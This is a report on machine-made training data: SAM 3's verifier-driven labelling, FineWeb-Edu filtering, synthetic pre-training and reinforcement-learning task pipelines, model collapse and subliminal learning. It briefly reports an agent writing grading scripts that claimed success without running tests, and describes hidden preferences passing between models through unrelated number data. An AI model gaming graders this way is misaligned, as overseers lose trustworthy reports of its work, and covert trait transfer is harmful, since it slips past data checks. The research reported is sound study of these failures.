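For this task, a label consists of a photograph, a phrase and a complete set of masks. The production line for photographs has five steps.

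1. Language models caption the photograph and pick out phrases. Models also suggest similar things that are not in it. For a photograph of a grey Siamese cat, these might include "tabby cat" and "Chihuahua". The line keeps the suggestions that fool the current version of SAM 3 into outlining something.
2. SAM 3 proposes masks for each phrase.
3. A verifier accepts or rejects each mask.
4. Another verifier decides whether the accepted masks cover every matching object.
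5. If any are missing, a person adds, removes or redraws masks, with help from the original SAM. People can also reject a phrase that is too vague to outline.

At first, people did all the verifying, on 4.3 million pairs of a photograph and a phrase. The researchers used these decisions to fine-tune a language model, Llama 3.2, to do both checks, so that people could concentrate on the pairs that failed. Over the next two phases, the researchers retrained SAM 3 thirteen times as new labels came in. The resulting dataset, which they call the high-quality set, has 146 million pairs and 52 million masks. The finished line then labelled another 1.7 billion pairs, with 1.4 billion masks, without any human checks. The researchers call this the synthetic set, although the photographs are real.

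Many of the labels called "high-quality" passed only the language models' checks, without a person's approval. To measure how good those checks were, the researchers took examples that several people had verified, set aside one person's answer and treated the majority of the others as correct. On individual masks, the model was right 77.7% of the time and the person 75%. On completeness, the model was right 81.1% of the time and the person 81.8%. The scores are low partly because each check had five or six possible answers, and partly because careful people often disagree about these labels.

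The verifiers' final training used around 10 million examples that people had labelled. Without further training, the verifiers could usually check masks on a new subject as well as people could. They were typically worse than people at judging completeness until they had learned from a few thousand human examples on that subject.

#### How much time the verifiers saved

Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same pairs. All the phrases concerned food and drink, a subject they had excluded from the training data for both SAM 3 and the verifiers.

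| Method | All pairs, average | Phrase present | Phrase absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person starts from the phrase | 90 seconds | 236 seconds | 71 seconds |
| A person starts from SAM 3's masks | 86 seconds | 205 seconds | 70 seconds |
| People verify, then correct failures | 50 seconds | 207 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Models verify, then people correct failures | 23 seconds | 152 seconds | 6 seconds |

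The full production line was nearly four times as fast as a person working alone, saving 67 seconds. Having a model propose the masks saved only 4 of those seconds. Splitting the job into quick checks and slower corrections, all still done by people, saved another 36, and the language models saved the remaining 27. Reorganising the work therefore saved more time than AI did, although the reorganised job still needed a model to propose the masks.

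Phrases that were absent from the image accounted for 86% of the time saved. They made up 88.5% of the pairs in the high-quality set, and the researchers used that share to calculate the averages. When a phrase is absent and SAM 3 proposes nothing, a verifier only has to confirm the absence. If every phrase had been present, the full production line would have been only about 1.6 times as fast as a person working alone.

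The absent phrases are useful for training, however. In a separate experiment, a model trained without any of the deliberately confusing ones scored 28.3 on Meta's main test, while a model trained with 30 of them per photograph scored 43.0. Language models have already cut the human time per absent phrase to 6 seconds, which contributes only about 5 seconds to the 23-second average, so there is little more to gain there. Making the production line much faster would require reducing the human work on objects that are present.

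Food and drink is also an unusual subject, with many obscure phrases, such as "kefir" and "pastille", that annotators had to look up before they could rule them out. Everyday phrases would take people less time, so the models would have less time to save. But SAM 3 and the verifiers might also do better on subjects they had trained on, leaving fewer corrections to make.

#### Video was slower

On video, the model's proposals made people slower. Labeling a video took 2,307 seconds (38 minutes) when people started from a phrase, and 3,221 seconds, 40% longer, with proposed masks and human verification. People found 9% more objects with the proposals, an average of 2.76 per phrase instead of 2.52, so each additional object took about an hour of extra work.

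Carion and colleagues explain that the proposals drew attention to objects that people would have overlooked, but that people then had to verify and correct them. The extra hour may be worthwhile for a test set, where a missed object counts as a wrong answer. For training data, people could use the same hour to label about four objects from scratch. The test included only phrases for objects that were present, and on photographs the production line saved the least time on such phrases. People verified all of the video data that Meta used for training.

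### Training with and without human corrections

The researchers also trained SAM 3 on different combinations of labels. They used a smaller version of the model and a shorter training run, so the scores are lower than those of the finished model. The score combines how well the masks fit when an object is present with how reliably the model detects whether it is present.

| Training labels | Score |
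|---|---|
| Existing datasets from other projects | 23.7 |
| Existing datasets and the synthetic set | 32.8 |
| Existing datasets and the high-quality set | 45.5 |
| All three | 47.4 |

Labels made without people raised the score by 9.1 points when the model had no better labels, but by only 1.9 points when it already had the high-quality set. Adding 1% of the high-quality set, about 1.5 million pairs, brought the score to 34.0, while adding 45% of the synthetic set, roughly 500 times as many pairs, brought it to 32.8.

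That ratio makes human correction look more valuable than it was, because the two sets also cover different subjects. The high-quality set covers the same subjects as the test. The synthetic set has only ordinary web photographs, with phrases from their captions. When the researchers scored these two kinds of material separately, the results were:

| Training labels added to existing datasets | Ordinary web photographs | Food and drink |
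|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| 1% of the high-quality set | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| 45% of the synthetic set | 34.5 | 30.1 |
| All of the high-quality set | 40.3 | 53.3 |

On ordinary photographs, where the two sets overlap, the full set of high-quality labels led the synthetic set by about 6 points. On food and drink the lead was 23 points, mostly because the synthetic set had little relevant material. Human correction improved the labels, but much of the overall difference came from Meta's choice of photographs and phrases to label.

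#### Learning a new subject without new human labels

If coverage was the main problem, machine-made labels on the right subject should do much better. To test this, Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 and its language-model verifiers without food and drink data, then used them to label food and drink data. They prepared three versions: SAM 3's raw masks, the same masks after the verifiers had checked them, and masks that people had checked and corrected. They then trained models on increasing amounts of each version.

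The raw masks improved the model a little. The machine-checked masks improved it far more, and at nearly the same rate as the human-corrected ones, trailing slightly at first but eventually catching up. The model trained on the machine-checked masks surpassed the combination of SAM 3 and verifiers that had produced them.

This is the strongest evidence in Meta's work that a data engine can extend itself, but people were still involved indirectly. Half of the training examples in the experiment came from the high-quality set for other subjects. Without them, every version did worse and the human-corrected labels led by more. The verifiers were trained on millions of human decisions. Wikidata, a public database that links specific concepts to broader ones, also helped SAM 3 with unfamiliar foods. If the model didn't recognize a particular dish, the program could prompt it with a broader category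 that it did recognize. In the terms of the theory section, the database added outside information to the loop.

### Three quarters of human performance

The finished SAM 3 scored 54.1 on Meta's main test, which is 74% of the human score of 72.8. Meta gives a range of 75% to 80% on the model's code page. SAM 3 reached 87% of the human score in crowded scenes, but only 59% on a set of common objects such as jeeps, bunk beds and ballot boxes. It also had trouble with specialised vocabulary, such as medical terms and types of aircraft.

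The human score depends heavily on how the researchers calculated it. Three people labelled each pair that was not deliberately confusing, and the 72.8 uses whichever two agreed best. On the pairs with three sets of labels, this method gave a score of 76.2, while choosing two people at random gave 55.5. The researchers scored the model in a similar way, comparing its answer with all three people's and keeping the best match, so the 74% is a reasonable comparison. However, 72.8 is a generous estimate of how well one person would match another.

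Machine-made labels caught up with human ones on food and drink only in the sense that the two sets trained equally good models. A model trained on plenty of human-corrected labels was still far less accurate than the people who corrected them. SAM 3 scored 53.4 on that subject, while people scored 78.3. At that point, better labels of the same kind might not have helped much, and the limit may have been the size of the model or the way it learned.

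Having the verifiers review SAM 3's output after training raised its score on the main test from 54.0 to 62.3, closing 44% of the gap with people. This is a generation-verification gap of the kind Song and colleagues measured in language models. The SAM 3 researchers see the gain as a sign that the model could improve further by training on more verifier-checked labels. The results with the synthetic set suggest that the choice of photographs would matter as much as their number.

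### What Meta's own figures cannot settle

Outsiders can check SAM 3's accuracy because Meta released the model and its test set. But the timings depended on Meta's own annotators, software and instructions, so another company with less experienced staff could get quite different numbers.

The 23 seconds per pair covers annotation, but not the cost of the computing, the engineers who built the production line or the human decisions that trained the verifiers. Those costs are small per pair when a company spreads them over 146 million pairs. For a hospital that wants to label 5,000 scans, they could exceed the saving, unless it can use someone else's verifiers.

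Meta also wrote the rules for both the training labels and the test. Annotators used the original SAM to draw the test masks for SAM 3, although they did not see SAM 3's answers. If SAM 3 has learned the original SAM's mistakes at the edges of objects, it may get credit for them. The score for detecting whether an object is present is less affected, because it doesn't depend on the mask's shape.

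Companies also choose which projects to write about, and a team whose data engine failed would have less reason to publish its timings. Meta did report that its proposals slowed people down on video, which is some reason to trust the more favourable results.

The measurements can't show whether faster labelling sped up the research itself, because nobody ran the same project without it. The three papers appeared in April 2023, August 2024 and November 2025. Labelling became several times faster within each project, but the gap between papers barely shrank, from 16 months to 15. However, each project attempted something harder than the last, and without faster labelling the later ones might have taken years longer or never have started.

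### After outlining became cheap

Meta next used the outlines for a model that reconstructs objects in 3D from photographs. *SAM 3D* (2025) gives the average time for each part of the labelling. With SAM's help, a person took 10 seconds to outline an object, about an eighth of the time an outline took in COCO. The person then spent 80 seconds choosing the best of six to ten candidate shapes, and 150 seconds turning, moving and resizing the chosen shape until it fitted the scene.

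By then, outlining took up 4% of a four-minute job. The project collected 3.14 million shapes and 1.23 million positions in a scene. If each took the average time, people spent about 120,000 hours choosing shapes and fitting positions, more than they had spent making masks for the original SAM.

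## What language-model developers disclose about machine-made training data

Meta's three papers let readers follow one kind of label from 2023 to 2025. Language-model developers publish less, and their training data mixes many kinds of label. The most open developers do describe the stages at which models now do the labelling, starting with the choice of web pages to train on.

### Sorting the web

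Most web pages make poor training text, and there are too many for people to read. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published the best-documented sorting method in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The method started with FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text.

1. Meta's Llama 3 70B read 460,000 randomly chosen pages and scored each from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions asked it to think of school-level knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers.
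2. The researchers trained a small classifier to reproduce those scores, using 410,000 of the pages and keeping 50,000 for testing.
3. The classifier scored the whole of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors. The researchers kept the pages that scored at least 3.

The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. The researchers trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters, one on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb and the other on 350 billion from FineWeb-Edu. The educational pages raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The MMLU gain is larger than it looks, because random guessing on its four-option questions scores 25%. The cut-off of 3 was a compromise, since stricter filtering for education lowered scores on some tests of everyday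 common sense.

If a page averages 900 tokens, FineWeb has about 17 billion pages, and Llama 3 labelled one in every 36,000. That was enough because most of the classifier was already trained. It used an existing small model that turns a page into several hundred numbers describing its subject and style. The researchers left that model unchanged and trained only the weight given to each number. With hundreds of thousands of examples for a few hundred weights, Llama 3's random errors largely cancelled out. Llama 3 has more than 600 times as many parameters as the small model, so labelling every page with it would have taken very roughly four million hours of computing instead of 6,000.

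The classifier's F1 score of 82% measures its agreement with Llama 3, not with people. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tested the classifier by rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia, and the rewritten versions scored higher in all 26 subject areas. People who followed the original scoring instructions scored pages 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. The researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller. Still, if a classifier gives pages higher scores for an encyclopaedic tone, the errors will not cancel out across billions of pages, and a larger sample of Llama's scores would not correct them.

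Other developers have reused the recipe. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applied it to German, using a newer Llama model to score 500,000 pages. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, the developers ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two others over 7.75 billion pages. They graded each page by its best score, so a page could rank highly even if only one classifier gave it a high score. Reflection AI, an American company, sorted 97 billion pages for its first open model, Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the usual hand-written filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in its final collections of web pages on mathematics, code and science. Reflection instead trained small classifiers to find technical pages, and improved them using examples where they disagreed with a larger model.

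Before models took on this job, developers mostly relied on crude rules, such as discarding pages with too many short lines, so the models did not replace paid annotators on any scale. Machine labels let developers judge what a page was about.

### Text and answers written by models

Pre-training traditionally used text written by people, but models wrote much of the text used to pre-train K2-Horizon. Four of the six K2-Horizon models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The synthetic data included 259 million programming tasks, along with solutions by open models from Alibaba and OpenAI to about 250 million mathematics problems.

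The K2 team did not check most of this material. Nobody compared the mathematical solutions with known answers or ran the code. *K2-Horizon* justifies this by treating every token as a label for the text before it. If a solution of several thousand tokens contains "2+2=5", one label is wrong, but a model can still learn notation and method from the rest. Discarding the whole solution would lose those useful labels too. This is the theory section's argument for noisy labels, and it likewise fails when the writing model makes the same mistake every time.

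The team worried more about repetition, because a model repeatedly asked to write programming problems produces similar ones. They therefore gave it a random algorithm, a piece of real code and a random combination of settings, such as the difficulty and the field of application. They measured variety by compressing the results, since repetitive text compresses better. OpenAI's model still ended 73% of its programming tasks with "Good luck!", which the team had to strip out.

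The team's experiments also suggest that web text remains valuable. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture heavy in example conversations and mathematics averaged 40.5% on 13 tests, while one heavy in web text averaged 36.6%. But extrapolating from small models, the team predicted that the web-heavy mixture would do better in a model with 31 billion parameters, by 57.4% to 55.1%. The team adopted that mixture without training the alternative at full size, so the predicted advantage was not tested. The web category also includes some text that models had rewritten.

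After pre-training, developers fine-tune a model on example answers. In 2024, models were already writing most of these examples for some developers. Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B states that more than 98% of its fine-tuning and preference data was synthetic, with about 20,000 examples from people. Meta reported using more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for Llama 3 the same year, while still paying people to compare answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, on about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning problems answered by an earlier version of the model.

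The two open reports from November 2026 describe two ways of getting such answers. The K2 team mostly used other companies' models as teachers, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reflection generated its examples of reasoning and tool use with an earlier version of Beam, then filtered them for correctness. That earlier version was therefore labelling data for its own successor, the arrangement that matters most for accelerating research. Reflection used this stage mainly to teach formats and introduce useful habits, and relied on reinforcement learning for most of the improvement.

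A student model can also learn from answers that its teacher could not have produced unaided. When a model failed some coding tasks, the K2 team let a second model with access to the correct solution insert hints into the first model's reasoning. This raised the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt from 54% to 73%. The hints brought in outside information, as the data processing inequality requires.

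Reflection wanted Beam to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer. People would be poor annotators for this kind of example, even if they worked for free, because whether "I don't know" is the right response depends on what this particular model has learned. Reflection therefore asked an earlier version of the model each question 16 times at several levels of effort, and used the results to build a training set. In about two thirds of the examples the model declines to answer, and in one third it answers correctly.

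People still contributed in less visible ways. Beam's practice conversations began with questions real users had asked chatbots. Reflection bought tasks with human-written scoring guides from outside suppliers. As in Constitutional AI, the developers wrote the principles the model should follow. Models then applied many of the resulting criteria, and Reflection adjusted its reward models to match human judgements.

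### When a program supplies the label

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, changed what developers need from labels. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely, so nobody has to write a good answer for the model to copy. The grader can check mathematics by comparing the final answer with a known one, and software by running a set of tests.

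Beam made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, using 10,500 processors. Grading them by hand, at one minute each, would have taken more than 800 years of full-time work. That is why this kind of training depends on automatic grading, although the figure, like SAM's billion masks, is not a measure of labour saved.

Good tasks with graders that developers can trust are then the scarce resource. *AutoGym* (2026) argues that these tasks and their training environments, which it calls "gyms", increasingly limit progress more than the learning algorithm does. Each task needs a clear instruction, an environment in which the model can act, and a grader.

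A task also has to be the right difficulty. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. Suppose a model tries each task eight times. If it succeeds half the time, 99% of tasks produce a mixture of successes and failures. If it succeeds 99% or 1% of the time, only 8% do.

Tasks therefore become less useful for training as models improve. Beam could reliably solve about 10% of its competitive programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end. A stronger model learns little from a programming problem it can already solve, whereas a photograph labelled "cat" can train any number of future classifiers. Developers still need new tasks even when labels are cheap, because each generation of models needs harder ones.

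Reflection collected several million candidate tasks from open collections, outside suppliers and its own model-driven production lines, and kept nearly one million. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives many reasons for rejecting tasks. For example, if the answer to a physics question is 3.5 m/s, the grader may accept 3.51 m/s on one occasion and reject it on another. It may also reject an answer calculated with 9.81 for gravity but accept one calculated with 9.8. Reflection had a model rewrite such questions to state the units, precision and constants. It also dropped questions that a weak model answered better than a strong one, because the answer listed as correct was probably wrong.

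### From a software change to a training task

*K2-Horizon* describes in detail how models can turn a pull request into a reinforcement learning task in five steps. A pull request is a change that a programmer proposes to a software project. Millions are public on the website GitHub, along with their discussions and tests.

1. Simple rules discard changes that only affect documentation or formatting, changes made by bots, and projects that few people follow. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS then scores the rest for how much they could teach and how easily the software could be made to run. The developers draw a sample balanced across 17 technical fields.
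2. A program separates the programmer's solution from the tests. A model writes an instruction that describes the change without giving away the solution, and a second pass removes leaked names and claims that the tests don't check.
3. An agent based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 builds the environment. It has at most 16 turns to install the software the project needs. It also writes the grading script.
4. The system runs the grading script twice. The script has to fail on the original software and pass once the programmer's solution is added.
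5. Another model attempts the task, and a judge reads the attempt for signs of 18 known faults, such as a missing package or tests that never run. If the instruction and the grader disagree, the system repairs one of them and tries again.

This produced about 64,000 environments that passed the automatic test in step 4, which required a grader to distinguish the old software from the new. The judge rated 38,000 of them (59%) as high quality, and the team used those for training.

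*Envs-FORGE* (2026) had a model write each task's instruction, files, solution, tests and environment together, and admitted the task only if the solution passed the tests. That condition alone would also admit a grader that passes everything. The test in step 4 rules this out by requiring a failure first, but the agent that writes the grader may still cheat. In early runs, the K2 team's agent often wrote scripts that reported success without running any real tests, so the developers had to add a model that reads each grader and monitors it as it runs.

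Having models check each other's work helps less when the models are alike. To produce office-work tasks, Reflection had an agent write an assignment, the supporting documents and a scoring guide. A model from the same family checked them, and the agent could revise its work up to ten times. Reflection then put the tasks that passed to a majority vote by models from a different family, which accepted only about 42% of them. This fits what Kohli found about shared errors, although the second check may simply have been stricter.

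The hardest tasks are the most difficult to judge, because a task that no model can solve may be valuable or broken. The K2 team also turned questions from research papers and specialist forums into 9,220 science tasks. Some tasks that a capable model failed on all four attempts were broken, most often because the reference solution and the grader contained the same mistake, so they matched each other and the grader rejected every correct answer. The team started checking the expected answer independently by putting it back into the original problem, and had a second model review each finished task.

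Machine-built environments can also share a flaw that checking each one separately would not catch. In 2.3 million practice sessions that Qwen3.5 recorded for K2-Horizon, the software was always in a folder called "/workspace". The model trained on these sessions learned to look there even when the files were elsewhere. On tasks that did not state the folder, it needed twice as many commands and its success rate fell by 40%. Each session was fine on its own, and the developers found the problem only after training.

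#### What the trained models gained

Developers train on many sources at once, so it is hard to tell how much machine-written tasks add to a finished model. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Beam scored 35% when 79% of its training was complete and 41% at the end. Reflection introduced a harder set of software tasks between those two points. The harder tasks and the additional training may each explain part of the gain. Reflection's software tasks also included some from suppliers and open collections, so the scores don't show how much the machine-written ones helped.

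K2-Horizon's largest model ranked first or second on most coding and agent tests in the team's comparison with four other open models from 2026. Its main weakness was expert-level science. These results show that a developer can build a competitive model with a lot of machine-made data, although K2-Horizon also learned from several strong models from other companies.

The Beam model practised no web searching for the first 83% of its training, yet its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks. It had spent most of that time on mathematics, science and programming. If skills transfer this well, developers can train models partly on subjects with reliable graders and improve them in others, so they may not need well-graded tasks for every subject.

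### Starting from the answer

A developer who starts with the answer doesn't need to label the example afterwards. For example, a program can count how often the letter "g" appears on a web page, then write a question asking for that number. The K2 team added one to five such counting questions to every page of more than 300 words in its best web collection. Ordinary code computed the answers, so the work required no graphics processors and no one had to check the results. For another dataset, a program generated writing assignments with precise conditions, such as a number of paragraphs or a forbidden word. A model wrote the responses, and the program kept those that met every condition, which produced 8.6 million examples.

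The same idea works for harder problems. Reflection had an agent remove a feature from working software and write instructions for putting it back. The removed code proves that a solution exists, and the grader must reject the software without that code and accept the software with it. For web searches, an agent started from a Wikipedia page and added clues that led back to it until only one answer fitted. For long documents, the K2 team had a model write questions about a short passage, then gave the model being trained the whole document, so that finding the same answer took much more reading.

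*TRACE* (2026) points out that if one program generates the tasks and another grades them, developers can produce labelled examples in very large numbers. The labels can also cover individual steps. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is a test for teams of AI agents, built from small problems with known answers that are linked together like the puzzles in an escape room. Because the researchers knew the right result of every step, a program could mark exactly where each of 5,200 recorded runs went wrong. Earlier test sets of this kind needed people or models to read the recordings. The problems were still hard for the models, and the best of the five tested, Claude Opus 4.8, escaped from 48% of the rooms.

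The method restricts what a model can practise, because a program can check a letter count but not whether an essay is persuasive. Reflection removed mathematics questions that asked for a proof or an explanation, because it could not grade them reliably, and questions with only a few possible answers, because a model could guess them. The K2 team's science pipeline also rejected opinions and answers in prose. For office reports and presentations, Reflection went back to having a model apply a scoring guide, so those labels have the usual weaknesses of machine judgement.

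Another problem is that a question built backwards from its answer is sure to have an answer but may be too easy. *AutoGym* warns that tasks a model writes in one go are often convoluted in wording but easy to solve. Reflection found its backwards-built search questions useful early in Beam's training but mostly too easy by the end. The K2 team had little success when it just asked a model for hard questions. It did better when a smaller model tried each batch and the model writing the questions was told which ones the smaller model had solved.

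### How much do people still make?

These reports do not give the share of a leading model's training data that people still make. K2-Horizon is unusually open, since its developers released most of the pre-training data they built. They say the pipelines behind such data are what open releases disclose least often. Reflection names three sources for its nearly one million tasks but, in describing how it chose them, doesn't give the number from each. Even this much detail appears not to be public for the strongest closed models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. FineWeb's creators ran their experiment partly because Meta had used a similar filter for Llama 3 without releasing the data, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the filter helped.

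A single percentage would be hard to interpret in any case, because it depends on what one counts. In the example answers for Beam's conversational training, multi-turn conversations made up 15% of the examples but 25% of the tokens. Direct safety requests and related cases made up 1.62% of the examples but 0.18% of the tokens. If people had written all the safety examples and none of the others, the human-written share would be nine times as large when measured in examples as in tokens.

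A small amount of human work can also control a much larger amount of machine work. About half of the 20,000 human examples used for Nemotron-4 trained the reward model, which then scored the synthetic answers. A person who writes one scoring guide may determine how hundreds of attempts are graded.

Much of the human work behind this data was done for purposes other than labelling. The K2 team built its coding tasks from changes that programmers had made, with tests, for their own projects. Its science tasks drew on questions that people had posted on forums, and Reflection's terminal exercises used forum threads in which someone had marked an answer as accepted. A count of paid annotators would leave out all of these people. New models will need new material of this kind, and it isn't clear how much people will keep publishing if they take their questions to chatbots instead.

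Reflection also used expert annotators to test its automatic quality checks, and revised the definitions that the checking models applied to every task based on their judgements. None of that work would appear in the training data, so a figure for the human share of the data would leave it out.

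## Experiments on inherited errors

The K2 team discovered only after training that its model looked for every project in the same folder. Other researchers produce inherited faults on purpose to measure them. Some of these faults slow research because developers have to spend time or money avoiding them. Others distort research because developers' tests miss them, and work continues at full speed with a worse model than anyone realises.

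### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of language models, each trained on text generated by the one before. The researchers first fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64 after each block, which produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process.

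Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28 when later models' training data included none of the original articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell only slightly when each round of training included a random 10% of the original data.

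A bell curve shows the mechanism. Suppose a program draws 100 heights from a population with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 10 cm. It estimates the average and spread from them, draws 100 new heights from the estimated curve, and estimates again. Each estimate of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is right on average, but the errors multiply. If one estimate is 20% too high and the next is 20% too low, the variance is then 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its starting value.

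With n examples per round, the typical variance shrinks by a factor of about e^(−1/(n−1)) each time. With 100 examples, it halves in about 70 rounds. By then, the share of people at least 20 cm taller than average has fallen from 2.3% to 0.2%, while the share within 10 cm of the average has risen from 68% to 84%. The average has typically drifted by 7 or 8 cm, because nothing ties it to real heights after the first round. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks towards zero if the process never stops.

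Rare categories can disappear much sooner. A category that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100 examples. If it is absent, a later model trained only on those examples cannot recover it.

Larger samples slow this down. With 10,000 heights per round, the variance would take about 7,000 rounds to halve. But real models also make errors in learning, which larger samples do not remove. This form of collapse also requires synthetic examples. If a model only labels real photographs, the rare ones stay in the collection, although their labels may be wrong.

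The loss can be hard to see. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained a generator of clothing images for six rounds on a mixture of real images and its own output, some of it deliberately distorted. At the end, a classifier still recognised more than a fifth of the images as bags, so counting bags alone would not have revealed the loss. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, and borderline images had taken their place.

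### Keeping the original data

In the harsher version of the Wikipedia experiment, each new collection replaced the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers are more likely to add new data to what they already have. The researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write an equally large set of new ones. They then trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far.

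The error rose with each round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so a fixed reference, rather than human authorship, protected the later models.

For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, the researchers could calculate the difference exactly. As a multiple of the error after the first round, the error is:

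| Round | Old data replaced | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

If the developer keeps the data from every round, the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the data when it arrives, so it adds 1/i² as much squared error as the first batch. These contributions add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first batch's contribution.

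The protection was weaker for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from its pictures. Keeping everything also takes more computing power, since the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. The extra data explains only part of the benefit. When the researchers used equally large collections of purely synthetic stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

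At larger scales, a moderate share of machine-written text can speed up training. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models at Meta. At large data budgets, training on a mix of one-third model-rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbook-style chapters written by a model gave clearly worse results. The experiment covered one round of generating text and training on it, so it does not rule out damage that builds up over several rounds.

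Researchers still disagree about how serious a threat collapse is. A position paper, *Position* (2025), concludes that several prominent collapse scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid. Another, *Position* (2026), argues that collapse threatens low-resource communities. Keeping the original data would offer less protection for a language with little text online.

### Filtering each round

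Developers can also filter each model's output before they train the next one, but not every filter helps. *No Model Required* (2026) tested a filter that scores a text's complexity by how its sequences repeat, without using a model. After six rounds of fine-tuning, the model trained on filtered output produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences than one trained on unfiltered output, and its vocabulary was 30% larger. Filtering by the probability that a model gave each text did not significantly improve variety.

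A verifier with outside knowledge can improve a generator's output as well as preserve its variety. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* describes a generator trained on 500 real images of handwritten digits, then retrained 40 times on its own output. The images degraded badly without a filter, but when a verifier kept only the most realistic 10% of the images of each digit, they improved to 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on 60,000 real images scored 17.56.

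The verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, so it added information that was missing from the generator's training data. Verifiers trained on fewer real images made the generator stop improving early or get worse. The method therefore still needs real data, but the developer can use that data to train a verifier instead of the generator.

### Consistent mistakes

A model trained this way ends up sharing its verifier's mistakes, as explained in the theory section. In a simulation by the same researchers, raising the number of examples from 100 to 5,500 over 60 rounds did not prevent this, and a stricter verifier made it happen sooner.

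A student model can copy its teacher's mistakes and still score well. Suppose a teacher mislabels 3% of road signs at random and always mislabels one rare type, which makes up another 1%. With enough examples, the student learns to ignore the random mistakes but repeats the consistent one, so it labels 99% of signs correctly.

If the developer then tests the student on more of the teacher's labels, the student scores 97%. A model that reads every sign correctly scores 96%, because it also disagrees with the teacher about the rare sign. The developer therefore chooses the worse model, though without losing any time.

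### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who reads the labels could at least find a misread road sign. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, as follows.

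1. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of random numbers.
2. A program discarded any answer that was not a properly formatted list of numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They asked this student for its favourite animal and compared its answers with those of a control student, which had learned from numbers written without the instruction.

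The student often picked up the preference. The effect was strongest when the researchers used politicians instead of animals. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump. But students became less likely to name some animals, including elephants and dogs, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect. Checking the data would not have helped much. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers of a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance.

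Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that, in the original experiments, the trait passed only between models that shared a base model or already behaved alike. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the connection between liking pandas and writing certain numbers is an accident of one network's internal structure, so a student has to start from nearly the same weights to learn the preference from the numbers.

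Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that sharing a base model is not strictly necessary, but that it matters a great deal when the student learns from numbers. They counted the runs in which a student gave the chosen animal a higher probability than every control student did. For small Pythia models, the results were:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in probability in those runs |
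|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Using different models as teacher and student gave much less protection when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With that method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, which teaches a student more per example than training on finished text does.

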